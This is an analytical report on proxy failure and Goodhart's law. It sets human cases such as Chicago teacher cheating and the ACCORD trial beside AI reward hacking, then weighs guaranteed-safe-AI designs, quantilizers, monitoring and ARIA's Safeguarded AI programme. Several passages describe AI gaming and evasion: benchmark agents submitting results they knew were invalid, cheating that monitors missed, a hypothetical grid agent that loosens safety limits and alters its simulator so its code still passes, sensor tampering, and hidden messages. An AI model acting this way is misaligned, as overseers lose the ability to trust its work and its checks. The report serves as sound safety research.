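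*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that understands its environment and chooses whatever policy leads to the best outcomes according to a fixed proxy. In this model, random behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. A perfectly capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains some minimum amount of information about what people want. The less likely the agent is to be able to bring about any particular outcome, the higher this minimum is, because the designer has to describe more acceptable alternatives. Marklund and colleagues also prove that there is a proxy for which limited optimization is better than none.

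The argument that the minimum number of bits is impractically large depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose an average value below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, an arbitrary objective would lead to a value of about 0.01, and an agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any given outcome. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. If the chance is one in a trillion, it requires 290 gigabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about the others. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People and trained models generalize much more flexibly, so the theorem is better evidence that the danger is possible than that it is likely.

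Many AI systems can also try new strategies much faster than people can, and with less risk. Chicago gave its test once a year, and a teacher who altered answer sheets risked disciplinary action. Gao and colleagues could generate 60,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score, and the 59,999 rejected answers used only computing time. This advantage shrinks when an AI system has to act in the physical world. Testing whether a new approach to managing diabetes prevented deaths would take an AI system as long as it took the ACCORD researchers, unless the system relied on a simulator, which would itself be a proxy.

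### Norms, incentives and punishment

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot with a human worker, each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. A vase then appears in their path. The robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention them either, but she walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

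Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nearly all human contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee every situation and it would cost too much to write them all down. Courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps. A simple rule like "change as little as possible" is a poor substitute, because what people want depends on the circumstances. If a robot is carrying boxes of medical equipment to trauma patients, nobody minds if it breaks a vase on the way, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a way for systems to draw on such outside norms.

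*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) treats this conjecture as an argument by analogy. Contracts and reward functions are both incomplete, but that doesn't mean they need the same remedy. The worker and the robot also differ less than they did in 2018, because language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and most could presumably explain why one shouldn't break the vase. But a model that knows a norm may still not follow it. The agents in *BAITBENCH* often submitted results they had recognized as invalid.

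People also follow norms because they fear punishment. An AI system has no salary or reputation in the ordinary sense, and the closest equivalent is training that penalizes bad behaviour. Like human punishment, this works only on behaviour that somebody detects, and it may teach the system to avoid detection. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a human worker has her own interests and needs an incentive to serve her employer, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal. This advantage for AI is smaller in practice, because a flawed reward gives the system a goal its designer doesn't want.

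A lesson from the economics of incentives may carry over to AI systems. When only one part of a job is easy to measure, a strong reward for that part can draw effort away from the rest, so it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them for test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of self-driving cars might likewise have to reward speed less than they could, to preserve cooperation with other drivers. The reason isn't quite the same, because an AI system doesn't get tired, but driving faster can still conflict with letting others merge.

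### Speed, copies and outside correction

Europe took six years to apply a better emissions test to every new car after researchers warned that the gap between official and real emissions was growing. If an AI system could find and use equally effective ways to game a test within days, most of the damage would come before the first review. AI systems can also return to cheating quickly. When Beigi and colleagues reintroduced a flawed reward, their model resumed cheating much faster than it had first learned to.

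A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and they will tend to share its weaknesses, whereas people differ more. Most Chicago teachers, for example, apparently didn't cheat even after the stakes rose. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024) argues that a varied and changing pool of agents makes proxy failure less severe, and identical copies would lose that protection. But human organisations can become uniform too. The gap grew for all the major car brands, apparently because their engineers used similar techniques. A developer can at least correct every copy of an AI model by replacing the model once.

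ACCORD's researchers moved patients off intensive treatment because a committee was watching deaths as well as blood sugar. The same safeguard can work for AI if somebody measures the goal separately and the system can't influence the measurement. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An outside inspector who relied on that simulator would see nothing wrong. Designers can usually fix a failure once they notice it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance.

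Testing and retraining are AI's clearest advantages over human institutions. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and compare the results, which nobody could do with a hospital manager. Developers can also collect new human judgements and update the proxy as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that if developers did this at *k* evenly spaced points, the final true score would rise by *βd* log *k*, assuming that the coefficients stayed the same each time. Each extra round would therefore help less, and going from ten rounds to a hundred would help only as much as going from one to ten. These advantages also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, whereas Volkswagen's software changed how the car ran when it detected an emissions test.

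Developers can also limit optimization pressure directly by penalizing a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual penalty can fail when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous score, which can make its average score arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero. The reward models they tested did not appear heavy-tailed enough for this to happen, but they caution that future ones might be.

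### Do overfitting and failing institutions share a mechanism?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that the harms of human-run targets do predict those of more capable AI optimizers. When a model overfits, training at first improves both its score on the training examples and its performance on the real task. Later the model learns the examples so closely that its score keeps improving while its performance on new ones stalls and then deteriorates. Sohl-Dickstein sees the same pattern when schools teach to the test or scientists earn bonuses for each publication, and he fears that AI will make people more efficient at pursuing almost every proxy measure at once.

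The comparison suggests remedies. Engineers add random noise during training to make overfitting harder, and a school could similarly hold quizzes at unpredictable times so that pupils gain less from cramming. Engineers also stop training when performance starts to fall on data not used for training, much as ACCORD's committee ended the intensive treatment.

But the mechanisms differ. An overfitted model fits chance patterns in a limited set of examples that don't hold more generally. Chicago's cheating teachers knew they were changing wrong answers, and patients in ACCORD were harmed even though their blood sugar readings were accurate. England's target doesn't fit the pattern of eventual harm, at least under the pressure the government applied. The shared curve gives us reason to look for a peak, but it isn't evidence that the cases have a common cause.

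Overfitting doesn't always get worse with capability, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. In his small demonstration, models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters were trained on the same ten data points. The smallest fitted the points roughly. The middle one fitted them exactly, but its predictions between the points were erratic. The largest also fitted them exactly, and its predictions between them were reasonable. Someone who had seen only the first two models would have expected the third to overfit even more.

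### The comparison with corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival by applying it to corporations. The argument holds that AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will differ from human ones, and that the systems will be powerful enough to take control of the future. Grace finds that most of this reasoning still seems to work when "corporations" replaces "AI systems". Corporations pursue profit, which isn't the same as human welfare, and they can do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so the argument seems to prove too much.

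Corporations may be less dangerous because the people inside them hold them back, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. Grace argues that anyone making the argument about AI has to state such reasons and show that they don't apply to AI. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. A corporation is a fairly small group of people whose values only partly agree and who lose a lot to poor coordination. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI systems to keep improving well past the level of corporations. They accept that economic competition could also lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but think this would happen far more slowly than AI progress.

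Jenner and Treutlein also disagree with Grace about small errors in an AI system's goals. Grace suggests that a system trained on plenty of examples may end up close enough to human values. Jenner and Treutlein agree that this would be fine if the error were small everywhere. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 1 point, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2 points worse on the true goal than the best option. They worry instead about a proxy that is nearly perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few, such as when an AI system tampers with the sensors people use to check on it so that everything looks fine.

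The reply shows that the reassuring record of corporations doesn't settle the question, because corporations have human limits. It doesn't establish how quickly AI systems will exceed those limits, or whether people will get better at controlling them in the meantime. The human record is also less reassuring if it includes governments, which are more powerful than corporations and have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them.

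### Failures are easier to find than successes

People write more about targets that fail than about targets that work, and reviews of famous failures leave out the successes. Suppose 20 of every 100 targets fail badly, and researchers write up 80% of the failures but only 5% of the successes. The literature will then contain 16 failures and 4 successes, so a reader would conclude that 80% of targets fail when the true figure is 20%.

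Choosing a trial because it was alarming affects some conclusions more than others. It doesn't make ACCORD's comparison between its two groups any less valid, but choosing ACCORD over ADVANCE would badly distort an estimate of how often lower blood sugar targets kill people.

The bias also affects AI research. Researchers design tests like *ImpossibleBench* to provoke cheating, and the most entertaining exploits spread furthest. Marklund and colleagues observe that most published examples of reward hacking are harmless. Some of the worst failures may be missing from the published examples because the system concealed them. Jacob and Levitt's method missed nearly all small-scale cheating in their simulations, and AI monitors missed much of the cheating on *ImpossibleBench*'s larger projects.

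Successes, as well as failures, are easier to count with AI systems than with human-run targets. A developer can record every run of a model, including the uneventful ones, and have people check a random sample against the goal. Nobody kept a comparable record of the performance targets set for people around the world.

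## Guaranteed safe AI: what the cases imply for designs with verified limits

If a good track record can't rule out failure under a broader search, a designer can instead limit what an AI system may do, however hard it optimizes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that try to do this by releasing the system's outputs only after a separate component has shown that they stay within stated limits.

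### The proposal

The designs have three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier checks the system or its output against the specification and gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system itself works.

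Suppose an AI system plans how to run a power grid as cheaply as possible. The world model contains equations for how current flows and how hot the lines get, and the specification requires every line to stay below a certain temperature. The system submits a plan for the next day, and the verifier either proves that the plan meets the specification or rejects it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that each component can be more or less rigorous, and they rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standardised set of tests, roughly what Europe's car regulators used, is at level 2, and tools that automatically search for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the amount the check could have missed has a known limit. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, at level 1, to formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics, at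 level 4.

Their definition also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that is relevant to the safety specification. A grid model can ignore the price of bread, for example. But if the specification leaves out something people care about, the world model can leave it out too and still meet the requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate because of Goodhart's law, especially if the AI system is strong at optimization or planning.

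They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve optimization pressure. A system that maximizes a score without an upper limit always has a reason to keep searching, but once every line is below the maximum temperature, cooling the lines further does not satisfy that rule any better.

However, this reduces only the pressure on the specification. The grid operator still wants to save money, so the system will search for the cheapest plan that passes.

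### How selection finds the harmful plan

Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that pass the verifier is harmful, because it wears out transformers in a way the world model omits. Suppose also that these plans are the cheapest, because they save money by mistreating the equipment. The table shows how often the system would choose a harmful plan if it drew plans at random and kept the cheapest.

| Certified plans compared | Chance that the cheapest is harmful |
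| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The probability that at least one of *n* plans is harmful is 1 − 0.9999^*n*. The verifier makes no mistakes in this example, and every proof is valid. An inspector who examined 1,000 random certified plans would probably find nothing wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that harmful plans are cheapest. If cost were unrelated to harm, the chance of choosing a harmful plan would stay at 0.01% however many plans the system compared. If harmful plans were usually expensive, comparing more plans would make the choice safer. But sacrificing something the score ignores often saves money, as it did for Europe's carmakers.

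"One in 10,000" is an average error rate, so it describes a randomly chosen plan, but the system doesn't choose at random. A limit that holds for every allowed plan applies however the system searches, because whatever it chooses is one of those plans. If no allowed plan can shorten a transformer's life by more than 1%, then neither the cheapest of 100 allowed plans nor the cheapest of a billion can.

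A low average chance of harm can still provide some protection if the search is small. Keeping the best of *n* random plans makes any particular plan at most *n* times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw, so the chance of harm is at most *n* times the average. If the average is 0.01%, this limit is 1% for 100 plans. For 10,000 plans it is 100%, which provides no protection.

The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse when a proof relies on a world model learned from data. Even if the proof covers every plan, researchers may know only that the model's predictions were correct in 99.99% of tests. The guarantee then holds at best on average in the real world, and the optimizer may choose exactly the plans for which the model is wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe.

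*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that people can formally analyse, and cites methods for measuring how much error a simplified model introduces. This would help the grid operator only if the error limit applied to every plan the system might choose.

### Including outcomes that may never happen

A sound overapproximation includes every outcome that can occur, along with some that cannot. Suppose engineers don't know exactly how fast a transformer ages at a given temperature, but are sure it's never more than twice the textbook rate. The model can allow every rate up to that limit, and the verifier can reject a plan that would be harmful at any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly. The model contains a set of possible behaviours rather than a prediction of what a person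 will do, and the verifier checks the plan against each one.

Europe's rules for plug-in hybrids show how a worst-case assumption can weaken incentives. Regulators overestimated how often drivers would charge their cars. If they had assumed that nobody charges, charging habits could never have made the official emissions figure too low. But carmakers would have received no credit for the charging that does happen, so they would have had much less reason to build the cars.

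ACCORD, the diabetes trial, is a harder case because the doctors didn't know what they were missing. A model that covered what happened would have had to allow that lowering blood sugar with approved drugs might increase deaths. A verifier using that model would have rejected ACCORD's intensive treatment, and probably ADVANCE's too, even though ADVANCE found no extra deaths.

Overapproximation works best when people know which variable they are unsure about and can put a limit on it. If they widen the model to cover everything they can imagine, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

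### Stopping at "good enough"

The car industry provides some support for specifications that can be fully satisfied, since the emissions gap stopped growing, possibly because carmakers had met their target.

ACCORD shows that a target also has to be reachable by safe means. The intensive-treatment group as a whole never reached its blood sugar target, and the extra risk appeared among patients whose levels stayed high while doctors kept intensifying treatment. A system that can't meet a limit by ordinary means likewise stays under pressure to try extreme ones.

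A designer can also tell the system to stop once a plan is good enough at the task itself. The grid system might accept the first certified plan that cuts costs by at least 5%. If one certified plan in ten does that, and the system draws plans at random, the accepted plan is a random pick from the cheapest tenth. All the harmful plans are in that tenth, so the chance of harm is 0.1%, which is ten times the chance for a random plan but far below the 63% that comes from keeping the cheapest of 10,000. In exchange, the operator gives up any savings beyond what the cheapest tenth offers on average.

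### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the nonprofit MIRI, turned this idea into a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and chooses at random from that fraction in proportion to the original weights. Its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. For example, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as choosing from the whole base distribution.

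When the quantilizer discards everything outside the top tenth, the probabilities of the remaining actions must grow tenfold to add up to 1. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't grow more than tenfold.

The table shows this for the power grid, with random certified plans as the base distribution and their scores assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Choice | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
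| --- | --- | --- |
| Any certified plan | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% |

Each further step multiplies the possible harm by ten but improves the score by less than the step before. The harmful plans score highest in this example, so the actual chance of harm equals the upper limit in every row.

The guarantee is weaker when harmful actions are more common in the base distribution. Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff cheated in at least 3.4 to 5.6% of Chicago's classes each year. If a quantilizer imitated the tenth of classes with the largest score gains, the formula would allow cheating in 34 to 56% of its choices. If it imitated the top 2%, the formula's limit would exceed 100% and provide no protection.

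*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes another condition. Suppose an action's real value is its score plus an unmeasured part that is never positive and averages at least −*k* under the base distribution. Then the quantilizer's average real value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*.

If the unmeasured part can be positive, good effects can cancel out bad ones in the average. Suppose half of people's normal actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100. The average is zero, so *k* is 0. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer that keeps the top 50% will choose only harmful actions, each doing 100 of harm. Carey shows that if the unmeasured part has no upper or lower limit, quantilizers have no guarantee, though plain imitation of the base distribution still does.

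Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed scores, training them on recordings of people playing. In all three games, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents that maximized the flawed score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a simulation of a hopping robot, and only when they imitated the top 1% of recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee should have applied. These small experiments suggest that imitation prevented much of the harm and that adding selection often brought little benefit.

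MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If a system chooses from the top 10% in each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The limit on each decision therefore helps little when the harm comes from a series of individually harmless steps. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans. The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

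### Short time horizons

Suppose a world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a plan proven safe over *n* steps then has a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n* of being safe in reality. If *ε* is 0.1%, that minimum is 99% for ten steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest letting a system run for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

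Like any average, this calculation can be wrong for a particular case. An error rate measured on ordinary plans may be far too low for the plan an optimizer selects.

Harm can also occur after the period a guarantee covers. A guarantee limited to ACCORD's first four months would have excluded most of the time during which patients died, and one limited to a single school year in Chicago would not have covered the fall in scores that followed cheating.

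Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has suggested checking whether a system can still recover, instead of checking everything that might follow. The system would run alongside a simpler backup controller. Before each step, the verifier would check that the backup could still restore safety after that step. If it couldn't, the backup would take over immediately.

Limiting an AI system to conditions from which a backup controller can restore normal operation suits a power grid better than a hospital, because engineers can define those conditions for a grid. In the English eye department that delayed follow-up appointments, each delay might have looked recoverable until a patient lost their sight. The method also makes the system less useful, because the system can't use any strategy that passes through a condition the backup can't handle, even one that would be safe and much cheaper.

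### Monitoring and outside measurements

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If observations no longer match the world model, the monitor hands control to a backup. They note that simply switching the system off may be dangerous, for instance if it is driving a car.

A monitor can help only if its readings have consequences, which those of Europe's fuel meters so far have not had. But if the consequences are automatic, false alarms trigger them too. A monitor that checked the grid once a minute and raised a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 would interrupt normal operation about once a week.

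A monitor that tracks only variables in the world model can also miss the problem, as one that tracked only blood sugar would have in ACCORD. Measuring something outside the model has the best record of any remedy in the human cases, since it exposed both the extra deaths in ACCORD and the exaggerated score gains in Chicago. But it can be slow and expensive, and the measurement has to stay out of the system's objective, or it will become another proxy.

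Inspectors are more likely to find harmful plans by checking the ones the system uses than by checking certified plans at random. If one certified plan in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to check about 30,000 random plans to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. But if the system picks the cheapest of 10,000 each day, 63% of the plans it uses are harmful, and checking five of those would give inspectors a 99% chance of finding at least one. Checking the plans in use only works if inspectors can recognize the harm and the first harmful plan isn't a catastrophe.

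### Can a guarantee cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because proofs are about symbols and not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal bugs would not make its landing software fail. That didn't prove the rover would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

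Dickson considers biology much harder still. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful, Dickson argued, would require simulating how a new virus affects a human body over several years. The simulation would also need extremely detailed measurements of the body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit of what researchers could do. Even if the proof were valid, a buyer would have trouble checking that the machine matched the one in the proof.

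Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, replied that no such simulation is necessary. The machine could be limited to sequences on a list approved by a safety board. Engineers would then only have to prove that nobody can get around the list. Ammann suggested the less restrictive rule of checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus couldn't infect anyone.

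Both replies replace a difficult prediction with a cautious rule, as in overapproximation. They show that Dickson's full simulation isn't the only option, but the rules make the machine less useful. An approved list blocks everything new, including new medicines, and Ammann acknowledges that the rule about cell entry would block some helpful gene therapies. The proof also wouldn't protect anyone if the safety board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake.

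Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape, objects that its advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the framework is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees for AI in general when discussing why it is important. Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses the idea that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and points out that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee.

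Dalrymple and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor can reveal when it is not. The name "guaranteed safe AI" makes this condition easy to forget. The point about monitoring is right if "guarantee" means certainty about the real world.

Ammann concedes much of the point about scope and doesn't consider the approach a cure for all AI risks. In Ammann's view, it isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, and it is a poor fit for systems whose outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Ammann sees more promise in power grids, supply chains and research processes, and argues that many narrow applications could together do a lot of good.

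For AI systems that might hide messages in their answers, Ammann suggests not accepting an answer unless it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system could then give that answer or decline, but it couldn't choose between answers. This would also eliminate the selection problem in the power grid example, but most practical problems have many acceptable solutions.

Omohundro makes stronger claims than Ammann, arguing that any effective defence against powerful AI must use formal methods and that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any safety property a system has. The second claim overstates the theorem, which guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from the chosen axioms. Some true statements about programs don't follow from them, and even when a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

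Another critic in the same debate distinguished between proving that a program behaves as intended and proving that it can't harm anything else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the world model would have to include every other piece of software the program might affect.

In reply to Dickson's critics and supporters, Omohundro described the aim as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. This is a more modest and achievable goal than proving that an AI system's actions are harmless, because engineers would only have to prove properties of the system they want to protect. But it does nothing for people or systems that lack such protection.

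Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to doubts about world models. They reason that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But the AI system's knowledge might be in a form people can't read or check, so their argument doesn't establish that anyone could build a world model suitable for verification.

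Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. His prediction about proofs has held up well, since AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long. Progress on models and specifications is much less clear, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described trustworthy simplifications of physical laws as challenging to construct.

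### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should only operate through a verified "gatekeeper".

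In late 2025 the programme abandoned a plan to spend £18 million on developing specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help. ARIA later cancelled its next round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

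Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan, Ammann explains that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption has proved false. This is a serious problem for the original idea, because a gatekeeper cannot limit an AI system whose users choose not to install one.

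ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that £20 million is available for this work. ARIA requires teams in its current call to state which kinds of attack their proofs cover, and a separate team will try to break each system. This is a sensible test because earlier searches found bugs at the limits of what the proofs covered. A further round of applications closed on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

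Good demonstrations already exist for software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which attackers failed to defeat verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In 2026, AI systems proved security properties of the library behind Signal and of many other open-source libraries.

Work on physical and social systems is at a much earlier stage. One ARIA team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and begun working with companies. ARIA reports no finished deployment from this work. Hatfield-Dodds called the wider agenda "vaporware" when the framework paper was less than a year old, and a defender reasonably replied that it was too early to judge. The criticism is now out of date for software, but no certified AI system yet runs a power grid or a supply chain.

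In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to become what people mainly have to trust as AI takes over the proofs, so the programme is also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising edge cases. A verified firewall could keep out even a very capable attacker who comes through the network, but it wouldn't stop the grid's own planning system from choosing a cheap plan that ruins the transformers.
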